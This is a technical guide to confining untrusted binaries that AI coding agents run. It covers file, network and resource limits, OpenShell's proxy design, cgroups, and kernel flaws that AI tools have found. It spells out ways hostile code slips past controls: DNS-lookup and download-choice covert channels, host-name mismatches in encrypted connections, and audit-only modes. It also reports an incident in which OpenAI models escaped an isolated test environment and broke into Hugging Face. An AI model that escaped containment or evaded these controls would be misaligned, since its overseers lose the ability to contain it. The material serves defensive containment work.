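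The group's sandbox, NatiSand, restricts native programs started by scripts in JavaScript runtimes such as Deno. Deno can restrict what a script does, but a native program that the script starts has all the user's rights. With NatiSand, the developer writes a policy that lists which files each native program may read, write and run. A program whose entry contains only its name gets no access to files, the network or shared communication channels. In one example, the download tool curl may write only `response.json` and connect to a single website. Landlock enforces the file lists. Seccomp and eBPF (a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel) restrict the network, named pipes and local sockets.

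Abbadini and colleagues confirmed that published attacks worked against the vulnerable versions, then repeated them with NatiSand enabled. All the attacks failed, and the applications still handled normal requests. This is useful evidence about hostile binaries too, because an attacker who takes over a parser can run code of their choice inside it. But the attacks predated the sandbox, and nobody had adapted them to get around it. NatiSand also depends on the host's kernel being secure, and it can't protect the runtime's memory from a native library loaded into the same process.

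NatiSand's delay was small enough for an agent's purposes. The checksum tool `b2sum` took 2.4 milliseconds without a sandbox, about 7 with NatiSand, 17 with Minijail and 22 with Sandbox2. Minijail and Sandbox2 are Google sandboxes that can use namespaces. NatiSand added about 13 milliseconds to curl, which took 81 without a sandbox. Part of NatiSand's advantage probably comes from preparing its restricted threads in advance, which an agent's launcher could also do if it knew the policies beforehand.

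NatiSand can also generate a policy by running a program through a set of tests and recording what it uses. This saves work with a trusted program, but Abbadini and colleagues warn against it for malicious code, which could request extra files during the tests and so gain permission to use them later. For a binary from an unknown source, the defender has to write the list of allowed files based on what the job needs.

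## What should it be allowed to reach over the network?

Nothing can recall data that has left the machine, so the network policy has to be in place before the binary starts. The safest policy is no network access, and many jobs run well without it.

### Running with no network

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses, routes and port numbers. A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, which carries traffic between programs inside the namespace and is off by default. If the launcher turns loopback on and adds nothing else, the binary can still create sockets and request connections, but the kernel has no route to anything outside. A test suite that starts a web server and sends requests to it still works, because both ends are in the same namespace. The equivalent for a virtual machine is a guest with no network device.

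Running without network access suits compilation, tests, file conversion and data analysis, as long as everything the job needs is already on disk. Jobs that seem to need the network often use it only to fetch packages. A trusted downloader outside the sandbox can fetch those from a fixed list, check them against known hashes and put them in the workspace. The binary then runs offline. This is safer than withdrawing network access partway through a run, as Sandlock allows, because no hostile code runs while a connection is available.

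The launcher still has two gaps to close. A socket stays in its original network namespace, so any connection the launcher leaves open keeps working after the binary starts. A network namespace also hides only those local sockets on the host that have no file name, so the launcher has to keep the rest out of the file system the binary sees.

### Why proxy settings aren't enough

Some jobs need a live connection. Developers usually first try to control it with a proxy, a program that makes outside connections for other programs and can refuse any that aren't on a list. The agent's software sets an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, and tools like curl read it and send their requests to the proxy. A hostile binary can ignore the variable and connect directly, much as a statically linked program ignores `LD_PRELOAD`.

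The host has to remove every other route to make the proxy compulsory. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, does this, and according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a program that ignores the proxy variables still can't get around the checks. An older edition describes a simple way to do this, in which the sandbox has its own network namespace and a single virtual cable leading to the proxy. The current version of OpenShell gives the agent's container no network and passes requests out through a separate channel.

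### What each kind of rule can see

Once all traffic goes through one place, the defender has to decide what to allow. A rule can allow one request and block another only if whatever enforces the rule can distinguish them.

| What the rule names | Example | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Port | TCP port 443 | Nearly all websites |
| Address | 203.0.113.7, port 443 | Websites that share the address |
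| Host name | `mirror.example` | Downloads from the site and uploads to it |
| Method and path | GET requests under `/packages/` | A needed download and one chosen to send a signal |

The kernel can enforce port rules through Landlock and address rules through its firewall, but rules about host names or individual requests need a supervisor or a proxy. Address rules can allow access to unintended sites because large hosting providers serve many customers' websites from the same addresses. Wang and Zheng warn that an agent allowed to reach a model provider's address may also be able to reach an attacker's site at the same address.

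A host name rule can distinguish sites that share an address only if the proxy checks the right name. The name usually appears twice in an encrypted web connection, once in the opening message, which the proxy can read, and again in the encrypted request. A hostile program can put a permitted name in the opening message and a different one in the request. If the same provider hosts both sites, it may connect the program to the second site. OpenShell's proxy normally decrypts web traffic and requires the name in the request to match the destination, which prevents this.

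Encryption also hides a request's method (such as GET to fetch something or POST to send it), path and contents. To see them, the proxy has to present itself to the program as the website, decrypt the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real site. The program accepts this only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed the proxy's certificate. OpenShell creates a temporary authority for each sandbox and configures common tools to trust it. In Sandlock, this inspection is optional.

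Terminating TLS at the proxy has drawbacks. Some programs accept only certificates they already know, and some servers require the program's own certificate, so the defender has to exempt those connections from inspection or do without them. The proxy also has to parse whatever a hostile program sends, and it holds the decrypted traffic of everything in the sandbox, so a bug in it is serious. A program can also encrypt data before putting it in a permitted request, in which case the proxy can check the request's destination but can't read the data.

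Two of OpenShell's defaults are too permissive for a hostile binary. If the operator lists a website without naming a protocol to inspect, the proxy allows every method and path. If the operator writes rules for methods and paths, the default "audit" mode logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode and switching to "enforce" once the rules match normal use. That is sensible for a trusted program, but a hostile binary may steal data with its first violation, so the operator should use "enforce" from the start.

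### Name lookups can carry data

To connect to `mirror.example`, a program normally sends the name to a resolver to get its address. The resolver queries other servers until it reaches one that answers for that domain. An attacker who owns `attacker.example` can run the server that answers for it. A lookup of `k7f2.attacker.example` then delivers the text `k7f2` to the attacker, even if a firewall blocks every connection the program attempts afterwards. A name can be about 250 characters long, enough for a 32-byte encryption key.

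The remedy is to look up only names on the permitted list. OpenShell sends each lookup to its supervisor, which checks the policy first.

Pinning the permitted addresses at startup, as Sandlock does, also prevents DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a permitted name changes its record to point at a machine inside the defender's network. But large providers change their addresses often, so a long-running program may lose its connection. A proxy that looks up the name for each new connection avoids this problem, but it must connect to the address it checked. A second lookup may return a different address, which creates another time-of-check race.

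Some addresses should stay blocked whatever the policy allows. On many cloud machines, a program can get credentials from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. OpenShell always blocks that address and the others in its range, along with loopback addresses. It allows private addresses, which home and office networks use internally, if the operator has listed the exact host name that resolves to them. This makes it easier to reach a company's own servers, but whoever controls the DNS record of a permitted outside name can point that name at an internal machine.

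### How OpenShell divides the work

OpenShell separates the process that intercepts requests from the one that decides on them. A small process runs beside the agent and traps its network calls. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, call this process the broker, while NVIDIA's *Architecture* confusingly calls it the sandbox. The supervisor runs somewhere else, usually in its own container. A request takes this route:

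1. The program tries to open a TCP connection or look up a name. Seccomp notification hands the call to the broker.
2. The broker identifies the calling program from the kernel's records in `/proc`.
3. It forwards the request to the supervisor over an encrypted and authenticated channel.
4. The supervisor compares the host, port and program with the policy. If they match, it looks up the name and checks the resulting address.
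5. The supervisor opens the real connection, adds any credential the policy allows, and relays the data.

An outer barrier blocks every path except the one to the supervisor. In Docker and Podman, two common container systems, the agent's container has networking turned off and reaches the supervisor through a local socket. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, that machine has no network device. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, needs a network rule that permits traffic only to the supervisor. Some clusters accept such rules without enforcing them, so NVIDIA advises operators to check that theirs are enforced.

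Running the binary in a container with no outside connection protects against mistakes in the interception. If the binary makes a network call that the broker fails to trap, the kernel handles the call inside that container, and the call fails.

The broker is exposed because it runs on the agent's side of the boundary, so it makes no policy decisions and stores no credentials. It can verify the supervisor's access token but can't create one. A binary that took over the broker could invent requests, but the supervisor would still check each destination against the policy.

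Such a binary could, however, misreport which program made a request. This matters because OpenShell's rules name programs as well as destinations. Red Hat, which is working with NVIDIA on OpenShell, describes a policy that lets the agent's own software reach GitHub but blocks other programs in the sandbox. OpenShell also records a hash of each permitted program on first use and blocks the program if the file later changes. These rules make the logs more useful and stop accidents, but they are weak protection against hostile code. Even without taking over the broker, a hostile binary may be able to run a permitted program with arguments of its choosing.

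OpenShell doesn't let the agent start until the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place. If the channel drops, the broker freezes the agent. OpenShell then ends the run if the supervisor doesn't recover in time.

The separation is fairly new. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, next to the agent it restricted, and received the credentials there. A binary that broke through the agent's restrictions could have attacked the policy and the credentials directly. With the supervisor in a separate container, the binary must first cross another boundary, though with Docker and Podman both containers normally share a kernel.

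An operator can also widen the policy during a run. OpenShell blocks a request to an unlisted site and shows it to the operator, who may approve it. If the agent proposes the change, a formal verification tool checks what new access it would create, such as a new host that receives credentials, and holds risky changes for human review. The tool cannot determine whether the new site is trustworthy. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so if an operator hastily approves a site for a single download, the binary can still reach that site later.

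### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

If a program has an access key in a file or an environment variable, it can send the key to someone who keeps using it after the sandbox is gone. Many programs need only the result of an authenticated request, so the supervisor can keep the key and give the program a placeholder to use in its requests. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key only when a request is for an approved site and path, so the program never has a working key to leak.

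The binary can still steal the files in its workspace, so Red Hat's claim that a compromised agent then "holds nothing to exfiltrate" is true only of the keys OpenShell manages. While it runs, the binary can also use the real key by making any request the policy permits. If the key can delete a repository and the policy allows that request, the placeholder does not prevent the deletion. The key should therefore carry few rights, such as read access to one repository.

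The website can also expose the key by mistake. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that some sites repeat a request's headers in their response, which would show the real key to the program, and that a redirect can send the key to the wrong place. They suggest credentials tied to a private key, since a copied token is useless without that private key. The supervisor also has to read a request before replacing anything in it, so OpenShell rejects uninspected connections to sites that receive credentials unless the operator makes an explicit exception.

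Credentials are one reason to run the binary in a separate sandbox from the agent. Red Hat studied more than 20 sandboxing products and found three arrangements: the whole agent runs in one sandbox, a platform runs the agent elsewhere and sends its commands to disposable sandboxes, or the agent runs unprotected and only its generated code goes into a sandbox. If everything shares one sandbox, the binary runs alongside software that is allowed to reach the model provider and perhaps a code host, and only the weak per-program rules separate them. A disposable sandbox can have a much shorter list of allowed destinations because the binary doesn't need to contact the model.

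### An example with one package mirror

Suppose an installer has to download packages while it runs. It chooses them itself, so nobody can fetch them beforehand. It needs one site, `mirror.example`, and the defender writes these rules:

- The installer has no network interface, and its only channel leads to the supervisor.
- The supervisor accepts requests for `mirror.example` on TCP port 443 and looks up no other name.
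- It refuses private, loopback and metadata addresses, and connects to the address that it checked.
- It decrypts each request and allows only GET, under `/packages/`, with no body and no extra parameters.
- It doesn't follow redirects for the installer. If the installer follows one, the supervisor checks the new request like any other.
- If the mirror requires a key, the supervisor adds a read-only one to requests for that mirror alone.
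- The file view contains none of the host's local sockets.
- The supervisor blocks everything else and doesn't merely log it.

| What happens | Result under these rules |
|---|---|
| The installer connects straight to another site's address | The supervisor refuses, since the address belongs to no permitted name |
| The mirror's name changes to the address of an internal machine | The supervisor refuses the private address |
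| The mirror redirects a download to `files.example` | The next request fails because that host isn't on the list |
| The installer looks up `k7f2.attacker.example` | The supervisor refuses, and no lookup leaves the machine |
| The installer tries to use the host's container service through a local socket | No network rule applies, and the attempt fails only because the file view lacks the socket |

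The redirect test is the most likely to break legitimate software, because many mirrors keep their files on another company's servers. The defender can allow `files.example` under equally narrow rules. Allowing every host the mirror redirects to would let whoever controls the mirror decide which hosts the binary can reach.

A network policy isn't enough by itself, because programs may also be able to reach the host's services through local sockets. OpenShell's system-call filter allows these sockets, and on the older kernels OpenShell accepts, only the container's view of the filesystem prevents that access.

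Even with all these rules, the installer can send information through its choice of downloads. If the mirror offers 1,024 packages, each choice can carry 10 bits, so 26 downloads can send a 256-bit key to anyone who can read the mirror's logs. This is Lampson's legitimate channel again. Limiting the number of downloads reduces the leak, and fetching a fixed list of packages before the run removes it.

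### Permitted services have their own reach

The mirror in the example is a program with bugs, and mirrors usually have internet access so that they can fetch new packages. A binary that takes over the mirror gains that access, a risk the example leaves out by assuming that the mirror only serves packages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people write allowlists to prevent data leaks and overlook the danger that a permitted service could be taken over. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the reach of a permitted internal service contributed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

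GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. For a package mirror, this means blocking administrative functions that a download client never uses and letting the mirror connect only to the registries it copies from. Its normal traffic is short connections and small downloads, so an alert on anything else should produce few false alarms.

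OpenAI adopted a more general rule after the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it says it designed its new network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not by itself give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI gives no network layout or test results, so outsiders can't judge how well its systems meet the rule. But anyone can apply the rule to their own design by listing what an attacker could reach from each component if only that component were compromised.

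In the mirror example, a hostile installer can reach only the supervisor, as intended. A compromised mirror can reach the whole internet unless a firewall outside it limits its connections. It can also send altered packages to every other machine that uses it, so those machines need to check the packages against hashes from another source.

The supervisor has to pass the same test, but OpenShell's fence surrounds only the agent's container. The supervisor opens all the outside connections, so an attacker who controls it can reach anything its own network allows. To satisfy OpenAI's rule, the operator needs a second firewall around the supervisor, with settings the supervisor can't change. That firewall can be fairly crude, permitting only the addresses and ports that the current jobs need, because its purpose is to make the attacker defeat two separate barriers.

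## How are processor time, memory, disk and processes bounded?

A program can stay within every file and network rule and still make the host unusable by filling the disk, using up the memory or keeping every processor core busy. It can do this using only calls that a normal build also makes. The supervisor that is supposed to stop the program usually runs on the same host, so using up the host's resources delays the supervisor too.

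Suppose a program starts a copy of itself, every copy does the same, and the number of processes doubles every 10 milliseconds.

| Doublings | Processes | Time passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 60 ms |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 ms |
| 15 | 32,768 | 150 ms |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 200 ms |

A real machine slows down as its cores fill up, but not enough to stop a binary from quickly using up every process ID. Linux traditionally allows 32,768 process IDs by default. If creating a process takes 100 microseconds of processor time, eight cores can use them all in about 0.4 seconds, and the user then can't even start a program to kill the processes. No person can react in time, so a limit on how many processes the binary can create has to be in place before it starts.

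### Three places to put a limit

The oldest method limits each process separately. According to the Linux man page *getrlimit(2)*, every limit has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which caps the soft one. An ordinary process can lower its hard value but can't raise it, so a launcher can set the limits just before loading the binary.

Child processes inherit these values, as the GNU C library manual explains in *Limits on Resources*, but each child gets the full allowance again. With a memory limit of 1 GB, 64 processes can use 64 GB between them. The limit on the number of processes instead applies to the total number of processes and threads that belong to the same user. If a developer's desktop already has 900 threads and the binary runs under the same account with a limit of 500, the binary can't start any processes. A separate account for each sandbox avoids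 this. The kernel doesn't enforce this limit on processes with certain administrator capabilities.

A cgroup puts a single limit on a whole tree of processes. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2* that every new process starts in its parent's cgroup, and that a child cgroup cannot loosen a limit set above it. The launcher should put its child into the cgroup before loading the binary, because when a process moves, the memory it already uses stays charged to its old cgroup. The controls appear as files, usually under `/sys/fs/cgroup`, and the simplest way to keep the binary from changing them is to hide that folder from it.

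A virtual machine has a fixed amount of memory, a fixed number of virtual processors and usually a disk of fixed size. A doubling program can fill the guest's process table, but the host sees only the few processes that run the virtual machine. Those processes need some memory of their own, and the virtual processors compete with the host's other programs, so the host should put the whole virtual machine in a cgroup as well. Memory is the main cost, since a guest tends to keep any memory it has touched until it shuts down. (An application kernel such as gVisor still relies on the host's cgroups for its limits.)

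### The main cgroup controls

These are the most useful controls in cgroup v2, the current version:

| File | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Memory, as a soft limit | The kernel slows the processes down and reclaims memory, but kills nothing |
| `memory.max` | Memory, as a hard limit | If the kernel can't reclaim enough, it kills a process in the cgroup |
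| `memory.swap.max` | Memory that the kernel moves to disk | The kernel moves no more of the program's working memory to disk |
| `pids.max` | Processes and threads | Attempts to start another one fail |
| `cpu.max` | Processor time in each short period | The processes wait for the next period |
| `io.max` | Bytes and operations per second on a disk | Reads and writes take longer |

Processes need their own limit because, as Heo points out, a runaway program is likely to use up the process IDs before it reaches a memory limit. Processor time is limited with `cpu.max`. Setting it to `200000 100000` allows 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds, which is two full cores. `cpu.max` doesn't restrict real-time processes, which the kernel schedules ahead of ordinary ones, so the sandbox must prevent the binary from becoming one.

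When the kernel kills a process for lack of memory, the other processes in the cgroup normally keep running and may start a replacement. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill all the processes in the cgroup together.

A new cgroup restricts nothing by default, because its controllers are off until the parent cgroup enables them and each limit starts at `max` (no limit). To meet the refusal requirement, the launcher should write each limit, read it back, and refuse to start the binary if a file is missing.

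Heo describes memory tracking as "not completely water-tight". The tracking covers the program's own memory, cached files, network buffers and many of the kernel's records. Usage can briefly exceed even the hard limit. The host therefore needs some spare memory.

Choosing the memory limit is hard because agents' tools use memory in short bursts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 runs of coding tasks without any limits. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB in one run to 4,060 MB in another, which averaged 264 MB and stayed at its peak for only seconds. Memory use could change by 2.9 GB within one second, so a supervisor that checks once a second may react too late, whereas the kernel applies `memory.max` as the program allocates memory.

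Zheng and colleagues object that setting the memory limit at peak usage wastes over 90 percent of the memory, while setting it near the average kills useful work and loses the agent's accumulated context. Running the binary in its own disposable sandbox mostly prevents that loss, because the agent keeps running when the binary is killed. Memory is wasted only if the operator reserves it, and `memory.max` only sets a ceiling. But the ceilings of several jobs can add up to more memory than the machine has. For hostile binaries it is safer to accept the waste and start a job only if its full limit fits in the memory not already reserved for other jobs.

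Their own controller gives each tool call a separate cgroup and lets the agent declare how much it expects to need. In a preliminary test with several agents competing for memory, it cut the slowest response times of high-priority work by 29 percent. When the code is hostile, the declaration should only be allowed to lower the limit, because an attacker may have steered the agent into asking for too much.

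### What cgroups leave out

`io.max` limits how fast a program writes, but not how much it writes in total. A program limited to 50 MB per second can still write 30 GB in ten minutes. It can also create millions of tiny files, which take up little space but can use up the file system's supply of file records. After that, nobody can create a file there, even if the disk is half empty.

A file system of fixed size, with a fixed number of file records, limits both the disk space and the number of files a program can use. Some Linux file systems also support quotas on the space and number of files in a folder tree. If the sandbox uses copy-on-write, the layer that stores the changes must be on the limited file system. A supervisor that only adds up file sizes will miss deleted files that a process still has open, which still take up space. Files in a memory-backed `/tmp` count towards the cgroup's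 memory as well as that folder's own size limit.

The binary's output needs a limit because it leaves the cgroup. If the supervisor stores everything the binary prints, the binary can fill the supervisor's own memory or disk. The supervisor should stop storing output after a fixed number of bytes and pass only part of the text to the model.

The supervisor also needs to limit how long the binary can run, using a timer outside the binary's cgroup. `cpu.max` limits the rate of processor use, so a program can run under it forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time but still holds its memory and disk space.

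All programs also share some kernel tables and counters, such as the total number of open files, and cgroups don't divide up all of them. Per-process limits help a little, but a separate kernel is a more complete remedy.

### Stopping the whole tree

If the supervisor kills only the process it started when the timer runs out, Linux gives any orphaned children a new parent, and they continue to run. Killing the descendants one at a time is unreliable, because new ones can appear while the supervisor works through its list. Unix can signal a whole process group at once, but a program can move its children into another group.

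A better method, added to the kernel in 2021, lets a supervisor kill every process in a cgroup by writing `1` to its `cgroup.kill` file. *cgroup: introduce cgroup.kill* (Brauner, 2021) made this method ignore process namespaces, so a program can't avoid being killed by creating one. The kernel's tests include one by Brauner that checks that the method stops a program that keeps creating processes.

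Even so, the first version had a race in which a process created at the wrong moment could survive. In January 2025, the kernel developer Shakeel Butt proposed a fix that gives each cgroup a counter that goes up with every kill. The kernel records the counter's value when it begins to create a process and checks it again at the end. If the value has changed, the kernel kills the new process too. Butt marked the fix for stable kernels from version 5.14 onwards, so an unpatched host may still have the flaw.

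For a container, a sound order for the clean-up is:

1. Write to `cgroup.kill`.
2. Wait until the `populated` entry in `cgroup.events` is 0, which means no live process remains.
3. Collect the permitted results.
4. Unmount and delete the workspace and any file system in memory.
5. Remove the cgroup.

If the container has its own process namespace, killing the namespace's first process also ends all the others in it. Stopping a virtual machine is simpler because its processes exist only inside the guest, so they all stop when the host ends it. But the guest gets no chance to finish writing to its disk, so it has to send any results before then.

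### Counting from userspace

Sandlock uses a supervisor instead of cgroups to limit memory, processes and processor time. The supervisor ends the program when the total address space it has requested exceeds a limit. It also counts new processes and refuses those over the limit. To reduce processor use, it repeatedly pauses and resumes the program's process group. None of this needs administrator rights or any preparation of the host.

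But requested address space is a poor measure of memory use. A WebAssembly engine might reserve 8 GB of addresses as a guard area and use only 200 MB, so a 4 GB limit on requests would stop a harmless program. A cgroup would count only roughly the 200 MB. Sandlock's count can also miss memory use, because a program's main stack can grow without any of the calls it tracks. Wang and Zheng leave that to a separate per-process limit. The process counter also omits threads, which `pids.max` includes.

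Wang and Zheng therefore consider cgroups stronger against hostile code, but Sandlock can work with them. An administrator can give an ordinary user control of part of the cgroup tree, and Sandlock can then run inside it. The kernel enforces the totals, and the supervisor handles everything else.

### Work that the kernel charges to someone else

Corbet wrote in *A "kill" button for control groups* (2021) that processes in a properly configured control group can't deprive other groups of their resources. Gao, Gu and colleagues had already shown important exceptions in *Houdini's Escape* (2019).

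The kernel charges a cgroup for the work its own processes do, but a program can also cause work that its cgroup isn't charged for. The kernel may start a helper program, pass the work to one of its own threads, or handle it during an interrupt, when it charges no cgroup. A system service may also do work in response to what the program did.

Gao and colleagues tested this with Docker containers that had no administrator rights on the host and had limits on processor time, memory and disk traffic. They used a 12-core desktop computer and a dedicated 36-core Amazon server. They compared the host's total resource use with the amount attributed to the container, and ran a second container to measure how the first affected it.

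| Source of the uncharged work | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The host starts a crash reporter when a program crashes | The host used up to 207 times the processor time charged to the container | Turn off the host's crash reporter |
| A request to save all pending data affects the whole host | A neighbour's sequential writes fell to 2 percent of normal speed on the desktop and 13 percent on the server | Limit or refuse such requests |
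| The host's log service records certain events | About 20 percent of a core and 2 MB of writes per second on the server | Stop logging these events, or limit their rate |
| The container engine passes on terminal output | A container limited to one core caused about two more cores of work | Limit the output |
| The firewall checks network packets | About 40 percent processor overhead on the desktop with 10,000 rules | Give the binary no network, or use few rules |

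The crash reporter did the most damage. On the desktop, a container using 7.4 percent of one core kept all 12 cores busy, and a neighbour's processor and memory performance fell by about 95 percent. Moving the neighbour to a different core didn't help, because the kernel spread the crash reporters over all of them. A limit of 50 processes only reduced the amplification of processor use to a factor of 98 on the desktop and 144 on the server.

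The `sync` call, which saves pending data to disk, takes no arguments, so a seccomp filter can safely make it report success without doing anything. The binary's files then might not survive a power cut, which doesn't matter if the sandbox is temporary.

The logging case also complicates termination. On the desktop's slow disk, the log service continued to write long after the container had stopped. `cgroup.kill` can't cancel work that the program has already handed to another process. (Delays like these can also carry a covert signal between containers, which Gao and colleagues managed at 2 bits per second.)

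Gao and colleagues used Linux 4.15 and 4.20, so their exact figures may not apply to a current host. Cgroup v2 now charges delayed disk writes to the responsible cgroup on several common file systems, including ext4 and XFS. As they foresaw, this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the kernel charges the container that wrote the data, not the one that keeps forcing the host to save it. Gao's later project summary, *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, mentions several flaws that developers fixed in container software, but those fixes don't necessarily change how the kernel accounts for its own work.

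Newer measurements are scarce. A survey from September 2026, *From Hypervisor to Container*, still gives the figures of 200 times and 95 percent. *SchedBlame* (2026) describes a tool that identifies which cgroup was running while another waited for a processor. This helps find a noisy neighbour, but its developers have tested it only on the older cgroup v1, and it would presumably miss a container whose work is done by a helper in another cgroup.

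Operators can check for uncharged work by comparing a host's total processor use with the sum charged to its sandboxes. If the difference jumps whenever a particular binary runs, the host is probably doing uncharged work for that binary. A virtual machine reduces the problem considerably because the guest's kernel handles its own crashes and logs using the guest's processors. The host still does some disk and network work for the guest.

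### A quota sheet for a ten-minute job

Suppose an agent needs to compile and test a small C project from an unknown source. The developer is also using the machine, which has eight cores and 16 GB of memory. The binary runs in its own sandbox without network access, and the system's compilers are mounted read-only. These numbers are a starting point and would need adjusting for a larger project.

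| Limit | Value | Reason | When the job reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | Whole agent tasks in Zheng and colleagues' study took about 8 minutes at the median, including the model's time | The supervisor kills the cgroup |
| Processor | 2 cores | Enough for a parallel build, and leaves six cores for the developer | The job slows down |
| Memory | 5 GB | About a fifth more than the highest peak in the same study | The kernel kills the whole cgroup |
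| Swap | None | Keeps a memory shortage from turning into heavy disk traffic | The memory limit applies sooner |
| Processes and threads | 256 | A build on two cores needs a few dozen | Starting another fails |
| Disk writes | 50 MB per second | Leaves most of a typical solid-state disk's speed to others | Writes take longer |
| Disk space | 4 GB | Room for a 500 MB project and several builds | Writes fail with "no space left" |
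| Files | 100,000 | Room for 5,000 source files and many build products each | Creating a file fails |
| Printed output | 10 MB, of which the model gets the last 64 KB | Allows a noisy build, and errors usually come at the end | The supervisor kills the cgroup |

The sheet needs no separate limit on total processor time, because two cores provide at most 1,200 core-seconds in ten minutes. It leaves `memory.high` unset, since nobody will be there to raise the limit during the run, and slowing a runaway program would only make it run longer. The doubling program from the start of this section would reach 256 processes after eight doublings, and these would share two cores until the timer ran out.

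Two such jobs can safely run at once, with 6 GB left for everything else, but a third should wait. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated ten tool calls ten times each with different amounts of processor and memory, and found that smaller allocations made the calls slower and less consistent. In tasks where the agent measures a program's speed, such contention also changed the final scores, sometimes raising them. A wait before the job starts doesn't distort its measurements, and to the agent it looks the same as a slow reply from the model.

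After a failure, the supervisor should report which limit the job reached. This takes little work because the kernel already counts memory kills and refused processes for each cgroup. Without that information, the agent may run the same command again. Zheng and colleagues found runs of three or more repeated test commands in at least 85 percent of tasks, and in one case 56 in a row. Ten retries of a ten-minute job would take 100 minutes without breaking any limit in the table. The supervisor therefore also needs a time limit for the whole task, such as 30 minutes across all runs.

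## Does the binary need a kernel of its own?

Landlock rules, mount namespaces and cgroup limits all depend on the host's kernel, so a hostile binary that takes over that kernel can switch them off. If the binary runs on its own kernel, a flaw in that kernel does not necessarily expose the host.

### Why permitted calls are the problem

A system-call filter does not affect how the kernel carries out a permitted call. Suppose a filter blocks 300 of 350 calls, and one of the remaining 50 has a use-after-free flaw, in which the kernel frees a piece of memory but later uses it as if it still held the old record. If that memory now holds data the program chose, the kernel acts on that data, and in the worst case the program gains control of the kernel using only calls that the filter correctly permitted.

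Real filters usually permit far more than 50 calls. Docker's default filter permits 361 unconditionally, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count, which includes variants for different processors. gVisor's developers argue that a filter that suits most programs must expose most of the kernel, and that a strict filter must be written for a particular program. An agent can't write a strict filter for a binary it knows nothing about. The number of calls also understates the exposure, because a single call like `ioctl`, which passes commands to device drivers, can reach a great deal of kernel code.

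Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw from 2026, illustrates when a filter helps. It let an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copies of files that the user was only allowed to read. It became public on 29 April and affected most Linux distributions released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The flaw was in a cryptography interface that few programs need. The security company Bugcrowd said defenders who had already blocked that interface could patch at their normal pace.

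GhostLock is a use-after-free flaw in the kernel's futex code, which threads use to wait for each other. According to Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, the flaw's discoverers could use it to gain administrator access in about five seconds, with a 97 percent success rate, and to break out of containers. Nearly every multithreaded program needs futexes, so a filter can't block the futex system call without breaking ordinary software.

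A kernel flaw doesn't always let an attacker escape a container immediately. In Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*, an engineer at the company describes using Copy Fail to become administrator inside a container on its OpenShift platform almost immediately, but he or she could not reach the host. This supports layered defences, although it was one person's attempt with one flaw. GhostLock, however, can run the attacker's code inside the kernel, which gives the attacker control of those layers too.

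### The record of kernel flaws, and what AI has changed

AI systems helped find both flaws. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits the discovery of Copy Fail to a researcher at the security company Theori who used AI-assisted analysis. Another company, Nebula Security, credits its own AI platform with finding GhostLock, which people had overlooked for 15 years.

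In an early case from 2025, Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* described finding a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server using only OpenAI's o3 model. That flaw was open to attack over a network, and wasn't a way for a local program to gain rights. Cases involving local flaws of that sort became common in 2026. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a use-after-free flaw in the code that schedules network packets. In July, developers fixed a memory-writing flaw that an AI system had found in a little-used networking feature, though a program needed network administration rights to exploit it. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model wrote working exploits for local flaws in Linux without human help.

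The largest set of findings comes from OpenAI. In mid-October 2026 it used an unreleased model to search the latest Linux kernel for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7 percent of the kernel. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines and wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user administrator rights. OpenAI traced these exploits to 948 distinct flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw.

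OpenAI has a product to promote, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* compares the announcement to guerrilla marketing. In an early run, 20 of 200 successes reported by the agents had used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to exploit. OpenAI then added an independent check, and its researchers review every exploit before reporting it. Kernel developers had fixed 61 of the flaws by the end of the ten-day project, which is some outside evidence that the findings are real.

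Hardening the kernel seems to have made exploits only slightly more expensive. OpenAI's pipeline produced 21 exploits for about $33,000 on a hardened kernel with fewer features exposed. Each cost about $1,570, less than 25% more than on the ordinary system. The runs differed too much in scale for a precise comparison, but an attacker with a modest budget could afford either price.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a security company's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026. Most of these are probably of little use to an attacker, because kernel developers give a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security. SecurityWeek reports that the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use has only a little over two dozen kernel entries, although some attacks go undetected.

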